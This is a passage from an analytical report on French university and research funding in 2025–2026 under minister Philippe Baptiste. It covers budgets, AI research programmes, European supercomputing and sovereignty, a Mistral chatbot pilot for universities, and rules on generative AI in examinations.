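The main objection to the scheme was about money. SUFS said the government had cut 3.1 billion euros from higher education and research that year and was now asking exhausted institutions to pay at least half the cost of each newcomer. It expected them to do so by moving money from permanent jobs to temporary ones. Intersyndicale ESR (2025), a joint statement by university unions, called for enough funding for institutions to operate fully. Lamri Adoui, the president of the university association France Universités, agreed that France had to act urgently but asked for more money for running costs.

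Deputies had raised the same problem at the hearing of 19 February, before the recruitment drive began. Marie Mesmeur, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said that 60 of the 75 universities had run deficits in 2024 and that the new budget cut research and higher education by 930 million euros. Baptiste replied that her budget figure included other ministries' programmes, such as the dismantling of nuclear sites. He said that his own ministry's budget was rising by 137 million euros, and the part for universities by 300 million (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Philippe Baptiste*, 2025).

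The increase for universities left nothing extra for heating or teaching. By Baptiste's own account, 200 million euros of it covered higher pension contributions and the other 100 million paid for staff measures under the research programming law. He pointed out that universities together held more than 5 billion euros in reserves, up from 3.4 billion in 2018, but acknowledged that they had already committed much of this money to research and that some universities had no reserves.

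Baptiste told the Senate that the state would support hosts with "additional" money. Adoui likewise said that the 100 million euros would not normally come out of universities' budgets. Over the scheme's five years, that is 20 million euros a year, a small sum compared with what the state already spends. The ministry's budget in the table is the figure a deputy gave at the February hearing, and the research programme is the part of it that DGRI manages.

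| Compared with | Amount | 20 million euros as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's yearly budget | 26.8 billion | 0.07% |
| Yearly research programme | 7.9 billion | 0.25% |
| Rise announced for 2027 | 500 million | 4% |

Cancelling Choose France for Science would therefore have barely helped French universities as a whole. But the critics were right that only the state's half of the funding was new money, and the other half can be a large expense for a single host. If Aix-Marseille's 12 recruits each cost 1 million euros, the university and its partners would have to find 6 million. If each recruit received the maximum state grant, their share would rise to 30 million. For comparison, Mesmeur put the University of Rouen's deficit at 13.5 million.

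### The research budget to 2027

The research programming law was supposed to provide steadier growth, but the chair of the February hearing said that the 2025 budget would miss that year's planned increase. On 19 March, Baptiste announced a review of the law. He said the law had already brought nearly 4 billion euros to researchers and lecturers, and that a lecturer hired nine years after a doctoral contract now earned 650 euros a month more, a rise of 25%.

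Baptiste wanted the review to make research careers more attractive, simplify funding and draw more money from companies. He complained that some schemes did more to fill institutions' bank accounts than to support their laboratories. He also said that conflict-of-interest rules made it hard for public researchers to spend a day or two a week on research in a company, citing AI as an example. Relaxing those rules might do as much to keep AI specialists in public laboratories as a recruitment grant, since they could earn more without resigning. Baptiste hoped to finish the review before the summer and left open whether the changes would need a new law. Asked about speeding up the planned increases, he said he was willing to discuss it but first wanted to decide what the money was for.

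On 23 September 2026 he announced that the ministry's budget would grow by 500 million euros in 2027, split about equally between higher education and research, according to News Tank's *Mesre : + 500 M€ au budget 2027*. He also said the state would not impose new costs on universities as it had with pensions. The increase is a little under 2% of the 2025 budget. News Tank had described the law's remaining annual steps as 500 million euros, rising to 600 million, so the 2027 increase could at most match the smaller step.

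The Senate's culture committee questioned him again on 17 November 2026 about strained university finances, insecure jobs and France's decline in international research. Public Sénat's *Budget 2027* (2026) reports that he confirmed the indexation of student grants and one-euro meals for all students, neither of which funds laboratories.

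## AI research funding, European computing and generative AI in universities, 2025 to 2026

Baptiste tended to announce AI programmes alongside other ministers because much of the money came from France 2030 rather than his ministry's budget. The prime minister made the largest promise of 2025 and 2026.

### Clusters and robots

The nine AI clusters that Baptiste inherited reach only some universities. *IA et Enseignement Supérieur*, a July 2025 report to the ministry by Pascal, Taddei and colleagues, found that the clusters were beginning to organise AI training but did not guarantee that every student could get it. France had long trained AI specialists, but courses that teach future lawyers or biologists to use AI in their own field were rare. Frédéric Pascal was well placed to judge because he heads DATAIA, the AI institute at Paris-Saclay, which has its own cluster. The report called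 for students at every institution to have access to such courses and for a yearly count of the specialists trained.

Baptiste had already argued for teaching AI widely, telling the Assemblée nationale on 19 February 2025 that it seemed impossible to go on teaching and designing degree courses without taking AI into account. He also defended keeping medical training inside universities. He said future doctors would practise for forty years with fast-changing tools, so they needed contact with research and with other subjects, including computer science and AI. That is a good argument for the courses Pascal's team found missing, though the clusters could supply only part of them.

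In his next AI announcement, on 12 June 2025 at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he launched a 30 million euro robotics research programme with Chappaz and the industry minister, Marc Ferracci. The CNRS leads the programme, according to the joint press release, *France 2030* (Gouvernement français, 2025). It funds doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and engineers to work on how robots perceive their surroundings, move, and adapt to change. These problems are hard for AI because there is no stock of recorded robot movements comparable to the text that language models learn from, and because a robot's mistakes can break things or hurt people.

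The ministers' statements matched their portfolios. Ferracci talked about competitive and "sovereign" industry, and Chappaz addressed innovators and investors. Baptiste called the combination of AI and robotics an unprecedented scientific challenge and said France had all the tools it needed in its engineers and scientists. The programme is more than twice the size of Inria's later one on evaluating AI, but small for a field that needs expensive hardware. The same release announced 3 million euros for a single project on logistics robots that respond to spoken or written commands.

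### The audit of November 2025

*La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, is the most thorough review of this spending. The auditors were fairly positive about research, crediting the strategy with helping to build centres of excellence and public computing capacity. They counted more than 4,000 researchers working on AI in France. The country had risen from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, and stood third for research and training. The number of French companies working on generative models had grown from one at the start of 2023 to about ten by the time of the audit.

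Rankings like this are weak evidence about the effect of any one policy. A country's research capacity doesn't change much in a year, and successful private companies can lift its score whatever the state does.

The auditors found that the state had poorly tracked the 1.3 billion euros it put into the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022. It launched the second phase without evaluating the first, and planned to spend 1.1 billion euros from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, six months before the phase was due to end, it had used 35% of the credits, about 385 million euros. The auditors attributed the low spending to the slow start of most schemes. Some of the disruption was understandable, because ministers had drawn up the plan before ChatGPT appeared and then had to move money into generative AI.

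The auditors complained mainly about what the strategy had neglected. Its second phase was supposed to spread AI beyond specialists, but companies that wanted to adopt it got very modest support and the civil service had fallen behind. France had also failed to catch up in adapting its courses to AI, for both students and workers. The auditors said essential projects for schools and universities still had to be designed. This criticism applied partly to Baptiste's ministry, although most of the delay had built up before he arrived.

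### The 655 million euros

On 16 June 2026, the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised an additional 655 million euros for AI and said that a million public employees would get an AI chatbot, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). The chatbot at least addressed the auditors' point about the civil service.

The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, reported that no article of the bill dealt with AI and that the 655 million did not clearly appear in it, even though the state was creating a dedicated authority, ARIANE.

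This makes the promise very difficult for deputies to check, and the auditors had complained about poor tracking less than a year before. It doesn't prove that Lecornu dropped the promise, because French budgets group spending by broad policy area rather than by technology, and a government can pay for an announcement over several years or out of funds that parliament has already approved. Whether the money is provided matters to laboratories, because the sum is larger than the 500 million euro rise that Baptiste announced for his whole ministry in 2027.

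### Why AI research needs supercomputers

The work of training a language model grows with both the number of its parameters and the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A fairly small model might have 7 billion parameters and learn from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations

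At 400 trillion operations a second, a good rate for the Nvidia H100 chips in the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, one chip would need more than six and a half years to do the job. A thousand chips could do it in about two and a half days, but only if a very fast network connects them, because they have to keep exchanging results, so a university can't get the same effect by linking its office computers.

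Studying a finished model takes less computing than training one, but often still more than a laboratory owns. A company's online service usually returns little more than the model's answer, so researchers who want to know which internal calculations produced it have to run the model on machines they control. Storing a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 800 gigabytes, the entire memory of ten H100 GPUs, and processing text requires additional memory.

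Few countries in Europe would buy the largest supercomputers alone. EuroHPC lets them share the cost with the European Union, and the partners divide the computing time. Researchers in any participating country can apply for some of it, but they have to plan ahead, and reviewers choose between the proposals. A French team whose proposal is accepted can use a machine in Finland or Italy, at no charge if the research is public.

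EuroHPC's "AI factories" add staff and services to supercomputers. In March 2025 EuroHPC selected the French project, AI Factory France, and Baptiste and Chappaz welcomed the choice as confirmation of French excellence in AI and high-performance computing, according to the Ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche. The project gives researchers and companies a shared point of access to French public supercomputers, with training and help from engineers. That help is valuable to a biologist or historian who has never run a program on hundreds of chips. Companies use the same machines as researchers, so giving them better access can lengthen queues for everyone.

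### Baptiste's case for sovereignty

At the February 2025 hearing, Baptiste presented sovereignty and young people as the two main themes of his programme. He defined sovereignty as the ability of the French, "as French people and Europeans", to plan for the future despite uncertainty about technology, industry, democracy and values. He said research would provide this ability by keeping France from depending on others for its strategic interests. He described space, AI, health and electronic components as fields full of uncertainty and competition.

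Baptiste had also mentioned AI and space together in his handover speech. He did not explain the parallel on either occasion, but the history of Ariane supports his general point. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, on condition that the Europeans did not use it commercially. This helped persuade European governments to fund their own rocket. In 2024, while Baptiste was running CNES, Ariane 6 was late and Europe had to launch some of its Galileo navigation satellites with the American company SpaceX.

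The parallel is much weaker for chips. Europeans design and build Ariane, but no European company makes a chip that can compete with Nvidia's for training large models. Jean Zay runs on Nvidia chips, and Alice Recoque, the next-generation supercomputer planned for France, relies mainly on processors from AMD, another American company. EuroHPC therefore gives European researchers control over who uses the machines, but the most important parts still come from abroad. The dependence is partly mutual, because the factories that make advanced chips need equipment from the Dutch company ASML.

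The day before Baptiste's robotics announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the same trade fair that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. He also announced a multi-billion-dollar partnership with Mistral AI, the leading French developer of language models, and Macron called it "historic", according to AFP's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025). Mistral, France's best hope for independence in AI, was using American hardware to grow.

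Cloud services create a more immediate risk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the European market, and American courts can order them to hand over data stored in Europe. The companies could also suspend a customer's access overnight. A chip that a university has already bought will keep working regardless of American policy, although the university may struggle to replace it. Baptiste's case is therefore strongest for data and software, where Europe has alternatives it can use now. For chips, public research can at best prepare for independence many years away. The auditors' call for a "realistic" ambition on components seems right.

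### A French chatbot for universities

The ministry has tried to apply this idea to the AI tools universities use. On 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, 36 higher education institutions formed an alliance with Mistral and EdTech France, an association of educational technology companies. The institutions were worried about leaks of student and staff data and about unreliable answers, according to *Cycle de webinaires IA Sup* (2025), slides from DGESIP, the ministry's higher education directorate. Université Paris-Saclay, a member, described the alliance as part of the AI mission the ministry had given Pascal and Taddei in December 2024.

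The ministry then asked Amue, an agency that universities share for software and administration, to prepare a "sovereign, secure and responsible" tool. Baptiste announced the partnership with Mistral at VivaTech, as Sorbonne University reported. He said three pilot projects, on student services, teaching and purchasing, would come before the tool was extended to the whole sector.

So the ministry was backing one supplier before Pascal and Taddei delivered their report. They recommended giving universities access to several models, preferably European ones that use little energy, and avoiding contracts that would be hard to leave. The project's manager, Lucie Jacquet-Malo, also warned against being locked into one company's subscriptions. She wanted universities to pool their computing capacity, buy models outright and run them on their own servers.

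The trial has partly followed this advice. Universities can access one of Mistral's models through a data centre in Rennes, and a consortium of institutions offers five others that anyone can download. Amue's presentation *MISTRAL ESR* (February 2026) also describes a planned European call for tenders, so Mistral could still lose the final contract to a competitor or have to share it.

By 9 February 2026, 72 institutions had reserved 515 of the 540 available shares. Each share allows 150,000 tokens a day, which gives the whole trial 81 million a day. Divided among France's 3 million students, that would be 27 tokens each, or about 20 words a day. At that capacity, the ministry was still far from replacing the commercial chatbots that students already use. Amue wanted to use the trial to find out which uses are worthwhile, what they cost and how much computing they need, not to serve every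 student. Its eventual aim is to equip all staff and perhaps students too.

Pascal and colleagues estimate that their full programme, including training and shared infrastructure, would cost 300 to 500 million euros over the first five years, or 20 to 33 euros per student per year. This looks affordable next to the 655 million euros that Lecornu promised, but it would be a heavy expense for universities already in deficit.

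### Teaching and examinations

Universities have long used essays and homework as evidence of learning, and generative AI makes that evidence much less reliable. Schnell (2026) argues in *L'université à l'épreuve des machines* that universities mistook finished texts for signs of learning, and that they should stop trying to protect assignments and instead develop and test students' judgement. Pascal and colleagues likewise asked every discipline to work out assessments that still guarantee a degree's value.

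They found that most use of AI in universities came from individuals acting on their own, often without any rules from their institution. Both staff and students worried about its effects on thinking, ethics and the environment, and about growing inequality between those who used it well and those who did not. Some wondered why anyone should keep studying when AI seems to know everything. The benefits for teaching had not yet been demonstrated.

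Baptiste had answered at the hearing that students should be taught early how AI works and where it fails. His ministry has let universities set their own rules for examinations and helped them share ideas. It publicised a model charter of about four pages, which a network of universities wrote and any institution can adapt. The charter forbids people to claim authorship of AI-generated text or to invent research data. It also forbids teachers to let AI mark work or write feedback without supervision.

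The universities chose different ways to enforce such principles:

| University | Rule on generative AI |
|---|---|
| Orléans | Banned in assessments unless the teacher explicitly allows it |
| Avignon | Permission varies by course, with possible disciplinary penalties |
| Paris-Saclay | Covered by the plagiarism section of the examination rules |

The Orléans rule is clear and easy to apply in an examination hall. It is much harder to enforce on work done at home, because software meant to detect AI text misses some of it and flags some human writing, and a wrong accusation can do harm. Avignon's approach suits the differences between subjects better, though a student taking six courses may have to follow six policies. Treating AI use as plagiarism fits poorly in one respect, because there may be no original text to compare with the student's.

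Changing assessments would address the problem more directly, but it takes time. Université Paris-Saclay (2026) offers lecturers leave to redesign their teaching, along with courses on subjects such as AI and law. The ministry has added a national collection of teaching materials and a series of webinars, including DGESIP's *Développer les compétences transversales des étudiants pour des usages éthiques et responsables* (2025), a November session on students' ethical and responsible use of AI. These are useful and cheap, but each university still has to find people to turn them into courses.

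Not everyone accepts that universities should adapt to AI. *IA dans les universités* (Collobert, 2026) presented a debate between Guillaume Carbou and Olivier Wong on whether to resist AI or adjust to it. Wong is the Rennes vice-president who had presented the model charter at the ministry's webinar. Baptiste plainly supports adapting, which is also the position of the report he inherited from the mission launched in December 2024.

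A National Assembly inquiry questioned Baptiste on the subject in 2026, along with researchers, teachers and officials. In their 1 July report, *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, Chudeau and Calvez (2026) found that gaps in teachers' training were holding back the use of AI. They also found that the state had kept adding separate funding schemes without giving students and staff satisfactory access to the tools.
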